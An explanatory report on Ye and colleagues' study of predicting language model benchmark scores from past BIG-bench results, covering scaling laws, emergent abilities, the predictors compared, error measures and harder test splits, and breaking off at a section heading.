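# Predicting LLM capabilities from scale: the BIG-bench case study by Ye et al.

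## What the study asked and the records it used

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually release each new model in several sizes. They test what a model can do on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every run costs money, and there are many possible runs because each size of each model can be tested on each task with different prompts. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this testing a statistical forecast could replace. Specifically, they asked how accurately one can predict a score that nobody has measured yet from the scores that many models obtained on many tasks.

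Ye et al. found that how well a model's score can be predicted depends on how closely the known results match the case being predicted. When similar models had already done the same task, the best forecasts accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. The forecasts were much worse for a model larger than the rest of its family.

Qinyuan Ye, Harvey Fu, Xiang Ren and Robin Jia, all of the University of Southern California, posted the paper as a preprint in May 2023 and revised it that October. It was published in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a leading conference on language processing. They saw several practical uses for predicting performance. It could help people choose a model for a given task, let developers test only on the tasks that are most informative about the others, and show researchers which abilities are hard to predict and need closer study.

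### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

The study tested two ideas that pointed in opposite directions. One was the scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a language model will learn from the resources its developers put in. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured learning by the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When only the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, held it back, they found

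$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the parameter count and $N_c$ a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. They found similar power laws for the amount of training text and of computation, some of them holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Later researchers revised the details. The version now in widest use, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has one term for parameters $p$ and another for training data $d$:

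$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. Even for loss, finding this pattern takes some work. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they tried only four training configurations at each small model size, but they found an accurate one with 256.

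The other idea was emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted near-zero scores for the larger ones too, so Wei and colleagues concluded that this method cannot predict emergent abilities.

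That conclusion applies only to a forecaster who has just the smaller models' results on the task, so it is narrower than the word "unpredictable" suggests. A forecaster who also has GPT-3's results has some warning that LaMDA may jump too, though in this example they would have expected the jump at about a fifth of the model size where it happened. Ye and colleagues set out to measure how large a forecaster's errors are with that sort of extra information.

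Researchers also dispute whether the jumps are real. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 objection that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model must get five digits right to earn any credit. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 3%; at 90% per digit, it scores 59%. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but that it could not be used to predict when the jump would come. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't give partial credit. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the later literature that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

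The dispute matters less to Ye and colleagues than one might expect, because they predict the benchmark's own scores, including any jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) raises a harder problem for forecasters. It reports that abilities appear abruptly at points in training that vary with the random starting values, though earlier and more often in larger models. If that holds widely, some of the variation in scores is due to chance, and no list of model properties will account for it.

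Ye and colleagues call their work a loose extension of scaling laws and name three differences. They predict task scores rather than loss, use the model's family and the form of the prompt as well as the model's size, and train general-purpose machine learning methods on past results instead of fitting a power law.

Predicting task scores is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered or showed no trend. Wei and colleagues' evidence supports using more than model size to predict scores. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

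It is less clear whether to drop the formula. A power law gives a definite forecast for a model of any size, while a method that has only learned patterns in past results may not forecast sensibly outside their range. Later researchers have used both approaches. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law in the training budget describes the logarithm of benchmark accuracy well if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network beat a standard formula by 44% on average at predicting accuracy on 66 tasks.

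### BIG-bench and the filtering of its records

The past results came from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions. The tests include arithmetic, tracking the pieces in a chess game, guessing a film from emoji and recognising Persian idioms. BIG-bench's organisers had already published scores for many models, so Ye and colleagues did not have to run any language models themselves. They acknowledge that tasks invented by researchers may not resemble what people use language models for.

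Many BIG-bench tests are divided into parts, such as two-digit and five-digit arithmetic. The study treats each part as a separate task, and this report uses "task" in the same way. Each experiment record lists the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of shots (worked examples in the prompt) and the score.

Ye and colleagues filtered the records in six ways:

- They kept tasks that consist of a fixed list of questions and dropped those that run as programs.
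- They dropped two model families, T0 and T5, which had only 14 records each.
- They dropped tasks on which every model scored zero.
- They kept results only on each task's preferred metric, and only if that was exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L, which measures how far a model's text overlaps with a reference text. This step kept 93% of what was left.
- They removed averages over several parts of a test.
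- They removed tasks with fewer than 100 questions, whose scores are noisy.

Two of these choices bear on the results. A model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically land about five percentage points off on a test of 100 questions, through luck alone, so on the smallest surviving tasks even an excellent forecast could miss by that much. Dropping the all-zero tasks is fair in one way, since a run of correctly predicted zeros would flatter any method. But tasks that no model can yet do are also what Wei and colleagues called prime candidates for future emergence, and some of them left the data at this step. (Multiple-choice tasks on which every model guesses stayed in, because guessing scores above zero.)

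The remaining 56,143 records covered 51 models from 6 families and 134 BIG-bench tests divided into 313 tasks. Each record used 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 shots. There are 79,815 possible combinations of model, task and number of shots, and the records cover roughly 70% of them, assuming one record per combination.

| Model family | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
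| BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1 | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| BIG-G Sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion |

The records label some models a little differently: the largest PaLM appears as 535 billion parameters and the largest GPT-3 as 200 billion.

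Ye and colleagues acknowledge that six model families is a small number, and arguably there are fewer than six distinct ones. BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1 have the same design and training text but differ in sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into a model's answers. BIG-G Sparse is similar to both but uses only some of its parameters on each token. A forecaster predicting a missing BIG-G score can therefore often rely on the score of a nearly identical model, which isn't possible for PaLM or Gopher.

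The models are also old, dating from 2020 to 2022, and none is a chat model or a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). T0, which was trained to follow instructions, was among the model families excluded for having too few records. The tests are dated too. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models exceed 90% accuracy even on a subset of tasks that earlier researchers picked for their difficulty.

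### From a record to a prediction

The paper uses the word "model" for two quite different things. Here "predictor" always means the statistical model that estimates a score, never the language model that obtained it. Most predictors need numbers as input, so Ye and colleagues had to translate each record. One of their sample records has PaLM with 64 billion parameters scoring 0.23 on a task about describing lines of computer code, with two worked examples in the prompt. For the neural network and the tree-based predictors, the translation goes like this:

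| Part of the record | Value | Input to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Family | PaLM | A yes/no feature for each family; only PaLM's is "yes" |
| Model | PaLM 64B | A yes/no feature for each model; only this one's is "yes" |
| Size | 64 billion | Six numbers: three ways of counting parameters, and the logarithm of each |
| Task | Code line description | A yes/no feature for each task; only this one's is "yes" |
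| Metric | The task's preferred metric | A yes/no feature for each metric |
| Shots | 2 | The number of shots, rescaled |
| Score | 0.23 | None; this is the value to predict |

The three parameter counts are the total, the total without the embeddings (the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers), and a count adjusted for computation so that sparse models can be compared with ordinary ones. The full input is about 380 numbers, most of them zeros.

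Each yes/no feature identifies a task or model family without describing it, so the predictor can use the feature only if the training records include other results for that task or family. Nearly all the experiments therefore test interpolation, where the combination to predict is new but each part of it appears somewhere in the training records. When extrapolating beyond the range of those records, the predictor has little to use except the size features and the number of shots.

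The input omits training computation, the amount and make-up of the training text, and the release date, all of which plausibly affect a score. BIG-G was trained on about nine times as much text as GPT-3, and the scaling formula above includes a term for the amount of text, but no feature records it. Ye and colleagues say they often had no access to such information, and they assume that the family and size features stand in for it. That seems reasonable for a family with plenty of records, particularly since many developers use the same amount of text for every size in a family, but it doesn't help with a family that has no records.

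### How the study measures accuracy

Scores run from 0 to 1. Exact-match and multiple-choice scores already use this range, and Ye and colleagues divided the ROUGE-L scores by 100 to match. They did not subtract the score expected from random guessing, so a model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 0.25, not 0. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, does subtract it in its BIG-bench results.

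Their main measure of error is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For $n$ records with actual scores $y$ and predicted scores $\hat{y}$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum(\hat{y}-y)^2}$$

They also report $R^2$, which compares the predictor with someone who guesses the mean score $\bar{y}$ every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\hat{y}-y)^2}{\sum(\bar{y}-y)^2}$$

A predictor's $R^2$ is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does only as well as guessing the mean, and negative if it does worse.

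It is easy to convert between the two. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $n$: the top becomes RMSE squared and the bottom becomes $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{1-R^2}$$

Always guessing the mean gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation $\sigma$, so $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ is the share of that error that remains. An $R^2$ of 0.95 leaves $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%, which is considerably more than "95% explained" suggests, and an $R^2$ of 0.75 only halves the error. The study's neural network has an RMSE of 0.0500 and an $R^2$ of 0.9508, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.225.

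Ye and colleagues say an RMSE below 5% means that the predictor "on average mis-predicts by less than 5%". This is true because the average absolute error can never exceed the RMSE, but some individual errors can be much larger. The two measures differ because RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones extra weight. If nine of ten predictions are exact and the tenth is off by 0.158, the RMSE is 0.05 and the average absolute error is only 0.016. The 5% is also an absolute difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half the score of a model that scores 0.10.

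Ye and colleagues added a task-average correlation to measure whether a predictor can tell which models do better on a given task. The other two measures don't show this directly, because some tasks are easy for nearly every model and some are hard, and a predictor could get a respectable $R^2$ just by learning which are which. To compute the new measure, they correlate predicted with actual scores within each task, then average over tasks. They use both Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the relationship between predicted and actual scores is to a straight line, and Kendall's, which depends only on order. If there are no ties, a Kendall value of 0.6 means that the predictor puts 80% of the pairs of scores within a task in the right order.

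## Predicting missing results: methods and accuracy

Ye and colleagues compared seven predictors, ranging from a sum of three numbers to a neural network. Four of them come from recommender systems, the software that film services use to guess what a customer will like. A recommender system starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item and ratings in only some of the cells, and estimates the missing ratings. In this study, the rows are language models, the columns are tasks and the ratings are scores. Each task has a separate column for each number of shots, and the full table has 51 rows and 1,565 columns.

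### The seven predictors

The simplest predictor is an additive baseline:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_m + b_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $b_m$ is an adjustment for the model and $b_t$ is an adjustment for the task. As an invented example, suppose the average is 0.30, a strong model gets +0.10 and an easy task gets +0.20. The baseline then predicts 0.60 for the strong model, and 0.40 on the same task for a weak model with an adjustment of −0.10. It predicts the same 0.20 gap between these two models on every task, even one where both are guessing, and it can't represent a model that is good at arithmetic but bad at Persian. It can also predict impossible scores, such as −0.05 for the weak model on a hard task with an adjustment of −0.25.

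The adapted SVD (named after singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table into simpler parts) adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular task:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_m + b_t + q_m \cdot p_t$$

Each model has a short list of numbers $q_m$ and each task has a list $p_t$ of the same length. The predictor multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. To use invented numbers again, if the strong model's list were (0.5, −0.2) and the easy task's were (0.4, 0.1), the extra term would be 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, and the prediction would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. Training finds the values that best fit the known scores, without anyone choosing what the entries mean.

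Two nearest-neighbour methods do not use such a formula. The model-model version finds the models most similar to the target model and takes a weighted average of their scores on the task. The task-task version finds the most similar tasks and averages the target model's scores on them. A task's closest neighbours are probably often the same task with a different number of shots.

The other three predictors take the full list of about 380 inputs described earlier. Two of them, random forest and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees. A decision tree sorts records into groups by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the model has more than 50 billion parameters, and predicts the average score of the training records in the same group. A random forest builds each tree from a random sample of the records and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting builds the trees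 one after another, and each new tree corrects the earlier trees' remaining errors. The third predictor, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a simple neural network. It passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error.

Ye and colleagues suspect that turning the records into a two-dimensional table loses information. The table's rows and columns are only labels, so the recommender methods cannot use the fact that PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model lies between its 8-billion and 540-billion ones, or that two shots lie between one and three. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, for example by removing the size features from the MLP. The trees and the MLP are also more flexible than the recommender methods, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

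Later researchers continued to use table methods, but with fewer scores. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024) applies a probabilistic version to models that handle images as well as text, and gives a range of likely scores along with each estimate. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compared twelve methods, including a small neural network, and chose one closely related to the adapted SVD.

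### Accuracy on a random split

For the main test, Ye and colleagues divided the records at random into ten parts. They trained on eight parts, used one for tuning and tested on the last, then rotated the parts until every record had served as a test case once. The averages over the ten rounds were:

| Predictor | RMSE | R² | Task-average Pearson | Task-average Kendall | Seconds to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
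| Additive baseline | 0.122 | 0.707 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Adapted SVD | 0.099 | 0.808 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Model-model neighbours | 0.071 | 0.900 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Task-task neighbours | 0.070 | 0.905 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 5 |
| Random forest | 0.055 | 0.940 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 98 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.050 | 0.951 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 242 |
| MLP | 0.050 | 0.951 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 86 |

The MLP reaches an R² of 0.95. The additive baseline, which uses only how hard each task is and how strong each model is in general, already reaches 0.71, so 0.71 is a fairer starting point than zero. The MLP still does well against this baseline, removing 83% of the squared error it leaves and cutting the RMSE by 59%. But the nearest-neighbour methods, which mostly copy results from similar cases, reach an R² of up to 0.90.

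The random split also makes it easy for the predictor to copy from similar results. Suppose a model has results on a task for all five numbers of shots, and one of those results is in the test set. The chance that none of the other four is in the training data is about 1 in 600. So the predictor has usually seen how the same model did on the same task with a different number of shots. Accuracy fell when Ye and colleagues designed harder splits that remove these similar results from the training data.

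Based on the task-average Kendall correlation, the baseline correctly orders about 68% of the pairs of results within a task, compared with 81% for the MLP and 83% for boosted trees. The adapted SVD has a much higher R² than the baseline but orders results slightly less accurately, possibly because the correlation weights every task equally, while R² depends most on the tasks where scores vary widely.

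Even the random forest ranks results better than the MLP, although its RMSE is larger. Ye et al. found that the tree-based methods make more very large errors, which raise the RMSE but affect rankings less. They recommend the MLP when the exact score matters and trees for ranking models or settings. On the random split, however, boosted trees predict exact scores as well as the MLP does, so the reason to prefer the MLP for exact scores is that its error grows less on the harder splits. The MLP also trains in about a third of the time.

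### Which results are harder to predict

Ye and colleagues next sorted the MLP's test predictions into groups and calculated R² for each. Results were harder to predict with zero shots than with two or three, and for larger models than for smaller ones. The three BIG-G families were the easiest to predict, which the researchers attributed to the families' similar training.

These comparisons need some care because each group's R² depends on how much its scores vary. An RMSE of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.95 if the standard deviation is 0.225, as it is for the whole dataset, but only 0.75 if it is 0.10. RMSE has the opposite problem, since guessing the average gives a low error in any group whose scores barely vary. Ye and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

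A group might be hard to predict because its results are irregular, or because results from other groups don't help much. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained the MLP on one group at a time and compared it with the MLP trained on all groups. The MLP trained on all groups predicted every group more accurately. The gain was especially large for Gopher, which has few records. Its R² rose from 0.74 to 0.87, which halves the unexplained variation. The few Gopher results provide little evidence about how hard many of the tasks are, and results from other families can provide more.

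When the MLP trained on each group alone, zero-shot results were not clearly harder to predict than two- or three-shot results. The gap appeared when the groups shared training data, because predictions for the other groups improved more. Scores often jump when a prompt includes its first worked example and then change more steadily, so results with zero, one and two shots are a good guide to the three-shot result, but results with one, two and three shots are less useful for predicting the zero-shot result.

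Larger models seem harder to predict. Ye and colleagues divided the models into four groups by size and trained on 1,000 records from each, so that no group had more data than another. R² fell steadily as the models got larger. This is a problem for anyone who wants to save money on testing, because the largest models are usually the most expensive to run.

### Emergent tasks and the case of modified arithmetic

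The MLP's R² was 0.94 on emergent tasks and 0.95 on the rest. Ye and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities are harder to predict in general, but a difference this small could easily come from the different spread of scores in the two groups. Concluding that emergent abilities are nearly as predictable as others would be just as risky.

Most results on an emergent task come from models that haven't reached the jump in performance. Ye and colleagues took their labels for emergent tasks from Wei and colleagues, two of whom sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and classed 67 as emergent. On 42 of those, every model Wei and colleagues examined scored near chance until PaLM. PaLM accounts for only 3 of the 51 models in Ye and colleagues' data, so a predictor could do well on most of the records for these tasks just by learning the chance score. Some of the labels are also debatable. Wei and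 colleagues put BIG-bench's arithmetic task in a category called "other", although they noted that it emerges at 1 billion parameters.

Results for single tasks are more informative because differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise a predictor's score. The five tasks with the highest R² included *qa_wikidata*, which tests factual knowledge, *linguistic_mappings*, which includes forming plurals and past tenses, and *modified_arithmetic*. Scores on the first two rise steadily with model size, while scores on *modified_arithmetic* jump.

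BIG-bench's organisers have measures for both patterns, which they call linearity and breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. With scores $y_i$ in order of model size,

$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\text{root mean square of the steps } y_{i+1}-y_i}$$

$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\text{root median square of the same steps}}$$

where $I(y)$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest. Take five models with the invented scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every step is 0.2, so both measures equal 4. If the scores are instead 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.80, linearity drops to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 80, because the median step is tiny compared with the total rise.

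Ye and colleagues hypothesize that tasks with high breakthroughness can be predictable because the predictor doesn't have to foresee the jump from small models alone. Small models may show little sign of it. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters got nearly every modified-arithmetic question wrong. But the training records can also include the same model's results with different numbers of shots. If a model succeeds with one shot and with three, it probably succeeds with two. Results from other model families can help in the same way.

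The way R² is calculated probably also helps, because it compares the prediction error with the spread of the scores. If half the results on a task are 0 and half are 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, and an RMSE of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.98. On a task where the standard deviation is only 0.05, the same error gives an R² of zero. A large jump in scores therefore makes a high R² easier to get, provided that the predictor puts most results on the correct side of the jump.

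Ye and colleagues also inspected the five tasks with the lowest R² and found their scaling curves surprising. They didn't find out why, or whether these tasks have anything in common.

### Predicting from a task description

Ye and colleagues expected jumps to remain hard to predict from only a description of the task or the text of its questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied how well a language model can predict a score from a written description of a test, without seeing any results. They collected 2,290 scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers and paired each with a description of the task, the data and the scoring method. They removed dataset names and all reported results from the descriptions.

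The best forecaster Park and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, missed by an average of 14.7 points out of 100 on results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. The correlation between GPT-5's predictions and the actual scores was 0.69 for the earlier period and 0.62 for the later one. Boosted trees, one of the two best methods in Ye and colleagues' study, barely beat guessing the average when Park and colleagues trained them on numerical summaries of the descriptions. Seven doctoral students, who made only 140 predictions in total, also did only a little better than guessing the average, with an error of 19.6 points against 21.7 on their set of questions.

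GPT-5 might have memorized some published results, so Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, about the same as in the earlier test.

GPT-5 was better at judging which of two versions of a test would be harder, particularly when the actual scores were far apart. One pair was radio word puzzles that callers solve live and puzzles that listeners have a week to solve. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would get 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones; the actual scores were 65% and 6%. When Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, they found that GPT-5 had often predicted scores too close to those expected from guessing or underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning.

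These results mostly support Ye and colleagues' pessimism about predicting exact scores. The average error of nearly 15 points is about three times the MLP's RMSE, even though average error is the more lenient measure. The results don't settle the question about emergence, because Park and colleagues predicted scores for only two models and so had no curve across model sizes that could show a jump.

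### Collaborative Performance Prediction

Scores from many models are more useful for prediction than a description, but few collections of scores are as complete as BIG-bench's. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gathered scores from papers, technical reports, model cards and public leaderboards. Their table has 72 models and 29 tasks, with 56% of the cells filled. This gave them roughly 1,170 scores, about a fiftieth of what Ye and colleagues had.

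Sources often reported different scores for the same model on the same task, typically varying by up to 0.1, because testers used different prompts, model versions or numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues kept one score for each cell, so some of their prediction error reflects differences in testing that no method could predict from the table.

They also collected 12 facts about each model, such as its parameter count, training data and context window (how much text it can take in at once), and 4 about each task, such as the ability it tests. This allowed a comparison that Ye and colleagues had not made. Matrix factorisation, which resembles the adapted SVD without its additive terms, had an RMSE of about 0.147. A neural network given only the identities of the model and task had an RMSE of 0.126. Adding the facts reduced the error to 0.112, while a network given only the facts had an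 error of 0.132. The extra information therefore helps, as Ye and colleagues suspected, but a more flexible method helps even without it. The differences are approximate because each test used only 5% of the known scores, or around 60.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much each fact contributed to the predictions. Model family, context window and batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) mattered, as did parameter count and the amount of training data. Among the facts about tasks, the ability being tested mattered most. However, they entered missing facts as zeros, so a fact could look important partly because some developers disclose it and others don't.

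The paper's abstract reports that the method beats traditional scaling laws at predicting larger models' results, but it needs some of the large model's scores to do so. Without any, a scaling curve fitted to smaller models in the same family had lower squared error, although its predictions bunched around 0.5. The new method was more accurate once it had the large model's scores on two tasks. Across twelve models, adding two known scores reduced the error for eight and increased it for four. The RMSE fell from 0.24 to 0.13 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, but rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for Google's Gemma 7B.

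Scores from a couple of models could make a bigger difference when predicting results on a new task. When Zhang and colleagues treated BIG-bench Hard, a subset of difficult BIG-bench tasks, as a single task with no known scores, the RMSE was 0.27. With scores from two models, it fell to 0.09.

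## Predicting new model families and larger models

On the random split, the predictor can usually rely on the same model's scores on the same task with other numbers of worked examples ("shots"). Few people need such a forecast, since anyone who has tested a model with one and with three examples can easily test it with two. Ye and colleagues therefore designed four harder splits that withhold related results together. In an appendix, they also tested the predictor on models larger than the rest of their family.

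### Four harder splits

Suppose the predictor has to estimate the two-shot score of GPT-3's 6-billion-parameter model on elementary maths. The splits differ in what else they withhold:

- **L2.1** withholds that model's elementary maths scores for every number of shots. The predictor can still use other sizes of GPT-3 on elementary maths.
- **L2.2** withholds the two-shot elementary maths scores of every size of GPT-3. The predictor can still use the same models' scores with one and three shots.
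- **L3** withholds every GPT-3 score on elementary maths. The predictor has to work from other families' scores on elementary maths and GPT-3's scores on other tasks.
- **L3 Composition** withholds whole families on whole sets of tasks. For example, GPT-3 and Gopher might lose all their scores on a third of the tasks, elementary maths among them.

For L3 Composition, the researchers divided the six families into three groups and the tasks into another three, then withheld each of the nine pairings in turn. Each pairing holds about a ninth of the records, close to the tenth that the other splits use for testing, so having less training data can't explain much of the drop in accuracy.

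| Split | MLP R² | MLP RMSE | MLP task-average Pearson | Boosted trees R² | Additive baseline R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.050 | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.707 |
| L2.1 | 0.925 | 0.062 | 0.70 | 0.910 | 0.706 |
| L2.2 | 0.939 | 0.056 | 0.74 | 0.923 | 0.658 |
| L3 | 0.892 | 0.074 | 0.66 | 0.821 | 0.654 |
| L3 Composition | 0.860 | 0.084 | 0.62 | 0.771 | 0.623 |

The MLP does slightly better on L2.2 than on L2.1, which suggests that a model's scores with other numbers of shots predict its performance better than the scores of larger and smaller models in the same family. The R² of the nearest-neighbour methods fell from about 0.90 to 0.81 on L2.2, which fits the researchers' suspicion that turning the records into a table loses information.

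Boosted trees match the MLP on the random split but fall well behind on L3 Composition, where their RMSE is 0.107, more than double their RMSE on the random split. Their accuracy also varies more from one round to the next.

The MLP's R² for a family's unseen tasks is still high, at 0.86, but its advantage over the additive baseline is smaller. Its RMSE is 39% below the baseline's on L3 Composition, compared with 59% on the random split. The advantage almost disappears for ranking. Going by the Kendall correlations, the MLP correctly orders about 71% of the pairs of results within a task, and the baseline orders 69%. The gap between the two correlations is smaller than the typical variation across the nine rounds. Someone who wants to know which of several new models will do best on a task could therefore pick the strongest model overall and do nearly as well as with the MLP.

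Even L3 Composition gives the predictor a lot of information about a new family, because the training records still include the family's results on the other two thirds of the tasks, roughly 200. Ye and colleagues compare this to a developer who tests a new family on some tasks to get a "sneak peek" at the rest. The similarity of the three BIG-G families also helps. If each group contains two families, at least one BIG-G family always stays in the training records for the withheld tasks, so the predictor always has a similar family's results on those tasks when it predicts a BIG-G model's performance. None of the splits tests the predictor on a family with no results at all.

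### Overestimated scores and false jumps

Ye and colleagues also examined individual L3 predictions, each covering one family on one task. The accurate ones had a close match in the training records, such as another part of the same BIG-bench test or another BIG-G family. The inaccurate ones were often overestimates, and several predicted a jump that did not occur. These errors probably have the same source as the predictor's success on *modified_arithmetic*. When other families' scores jump on a task, it also predicts a jump for a family whose scores stay flat.

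The researchers caution that they chose the inaccurate cases by their low R², which favours finding overestimates. For example, if a hypothetical model family guesses at every size, its scores might average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the predictor overestimates half of those scores by 0.6, R² is about −1,800. If another family has half its scores at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and the predictor misses the jump and puts them all at 0.2, the errors are just as large. But R² is only −1, because the actual scores vary more. Anyone searching for low R² will therefore find false jumps long before missed ones. Ye and colleagues still consider overestimation a common mistake, but counting the overestimates and underestimates across all the predictions would have been a better test.

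### Predicting a larger model

All four splits test interpolation, so the extrapolation tests in the appendix are more directly relevant to forecasting. The researchers ran these tests on parameter count and number of shots because only those two can go beyond their previous range.

The predictor extrapolated well to more shots, reaching an R² of 0.930 on three-shot results after training on results with zero, one and two shots. Larger models were much harder to predict. When the researchers withheld every result from the largest GPT-3 model, R² was 0.697. When they did the same for the largest PaLM model, R² was 0.154, with an RMSE of 0.271.

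For PaLM, the conversion formula gives $\sqrt{1-0.154} \approx 0.92$, so the predictor's error was about 92% of the error from guessing PaLM's mean score every time. The same calculation gives 55% for GPT-3. The comparison is a little harsh, since a forecaster wouldn't know the mean score of an untested model. But an RMSE of 0.271 is still bad, because it is larger than the spread of scores in the whole dataset, about 0.225.

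The GPT-3 test was probably easier than the PaLM test because it was only partly an extrapolation. The records include models from other families that are larger than GPT-3, such as Gopher with 280 billion parameters, but none near PaLM's 540 billion. The predictor also had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from, and the largest PaLM model is nearly nine times the size of the next. If scores on a task jump only at that size, the predictor can't learn this from any other model in the records. Ye and colleagues also connect the PaLM result to the difficulty of predicting emergent abilities.

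They then checked how much a little information about the withheld model would help. A predictor needs some records set aside for tuning, which means choosing its settings and deciding when to stop training. The researchers compared three variants, all tested on the same 90% of the withheld results:

| Variant | Use of the other 10% of the withheld results | R², three shots | R², largest GPT-3 | R², largest PaLM |
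|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | 0.930 | 0.697 | 0.154 |
| S2 | Tuning only | 0.937 | 0.819 | 0.573 |
| S3 | Training | 0.945 | 0.879 | 0.679 |

The improvement in S2 is striking because the predictor trains on no results from the large PaLM. The researchers conclude that the predictor overfits in S1, meaning that the settings that work best on smaller models are not the ones that work best on the large one. The way they represented the models may add to the problem. In S1, the yes/no feature for the largest PaLM is "no" in every training record, so training never adjusts its weights. Unless the researchers removed that feature, the weights keep their random starting values and disturb every prediction for that model.

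In S3, the predictor can learn those weights and how strong the large PaLM is in general. It also sees some of the model's results on the test tasks. If a model has results for all five numbers of shots on a task, and a random tenth of its results go into training, about a third of its test results will have at least one training result from the same task with a different number of shots ($1-0.9^4 \approx 0.34$). The predictor gets all this information from at most about 160 scores. But the RMSE is still 0.167, more than three times the error on the random split.

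The researchers call these findings preliminary. The findings cover only two models, and the paper gives one figure for each test, without repeated rounds. It also doesn't compare the predictor with the obvious baseline of assuming that the largest PaLM scores the same as the next largest on every task. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from PaLM and how much from the predictor.

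### Methods designed for extrapolation

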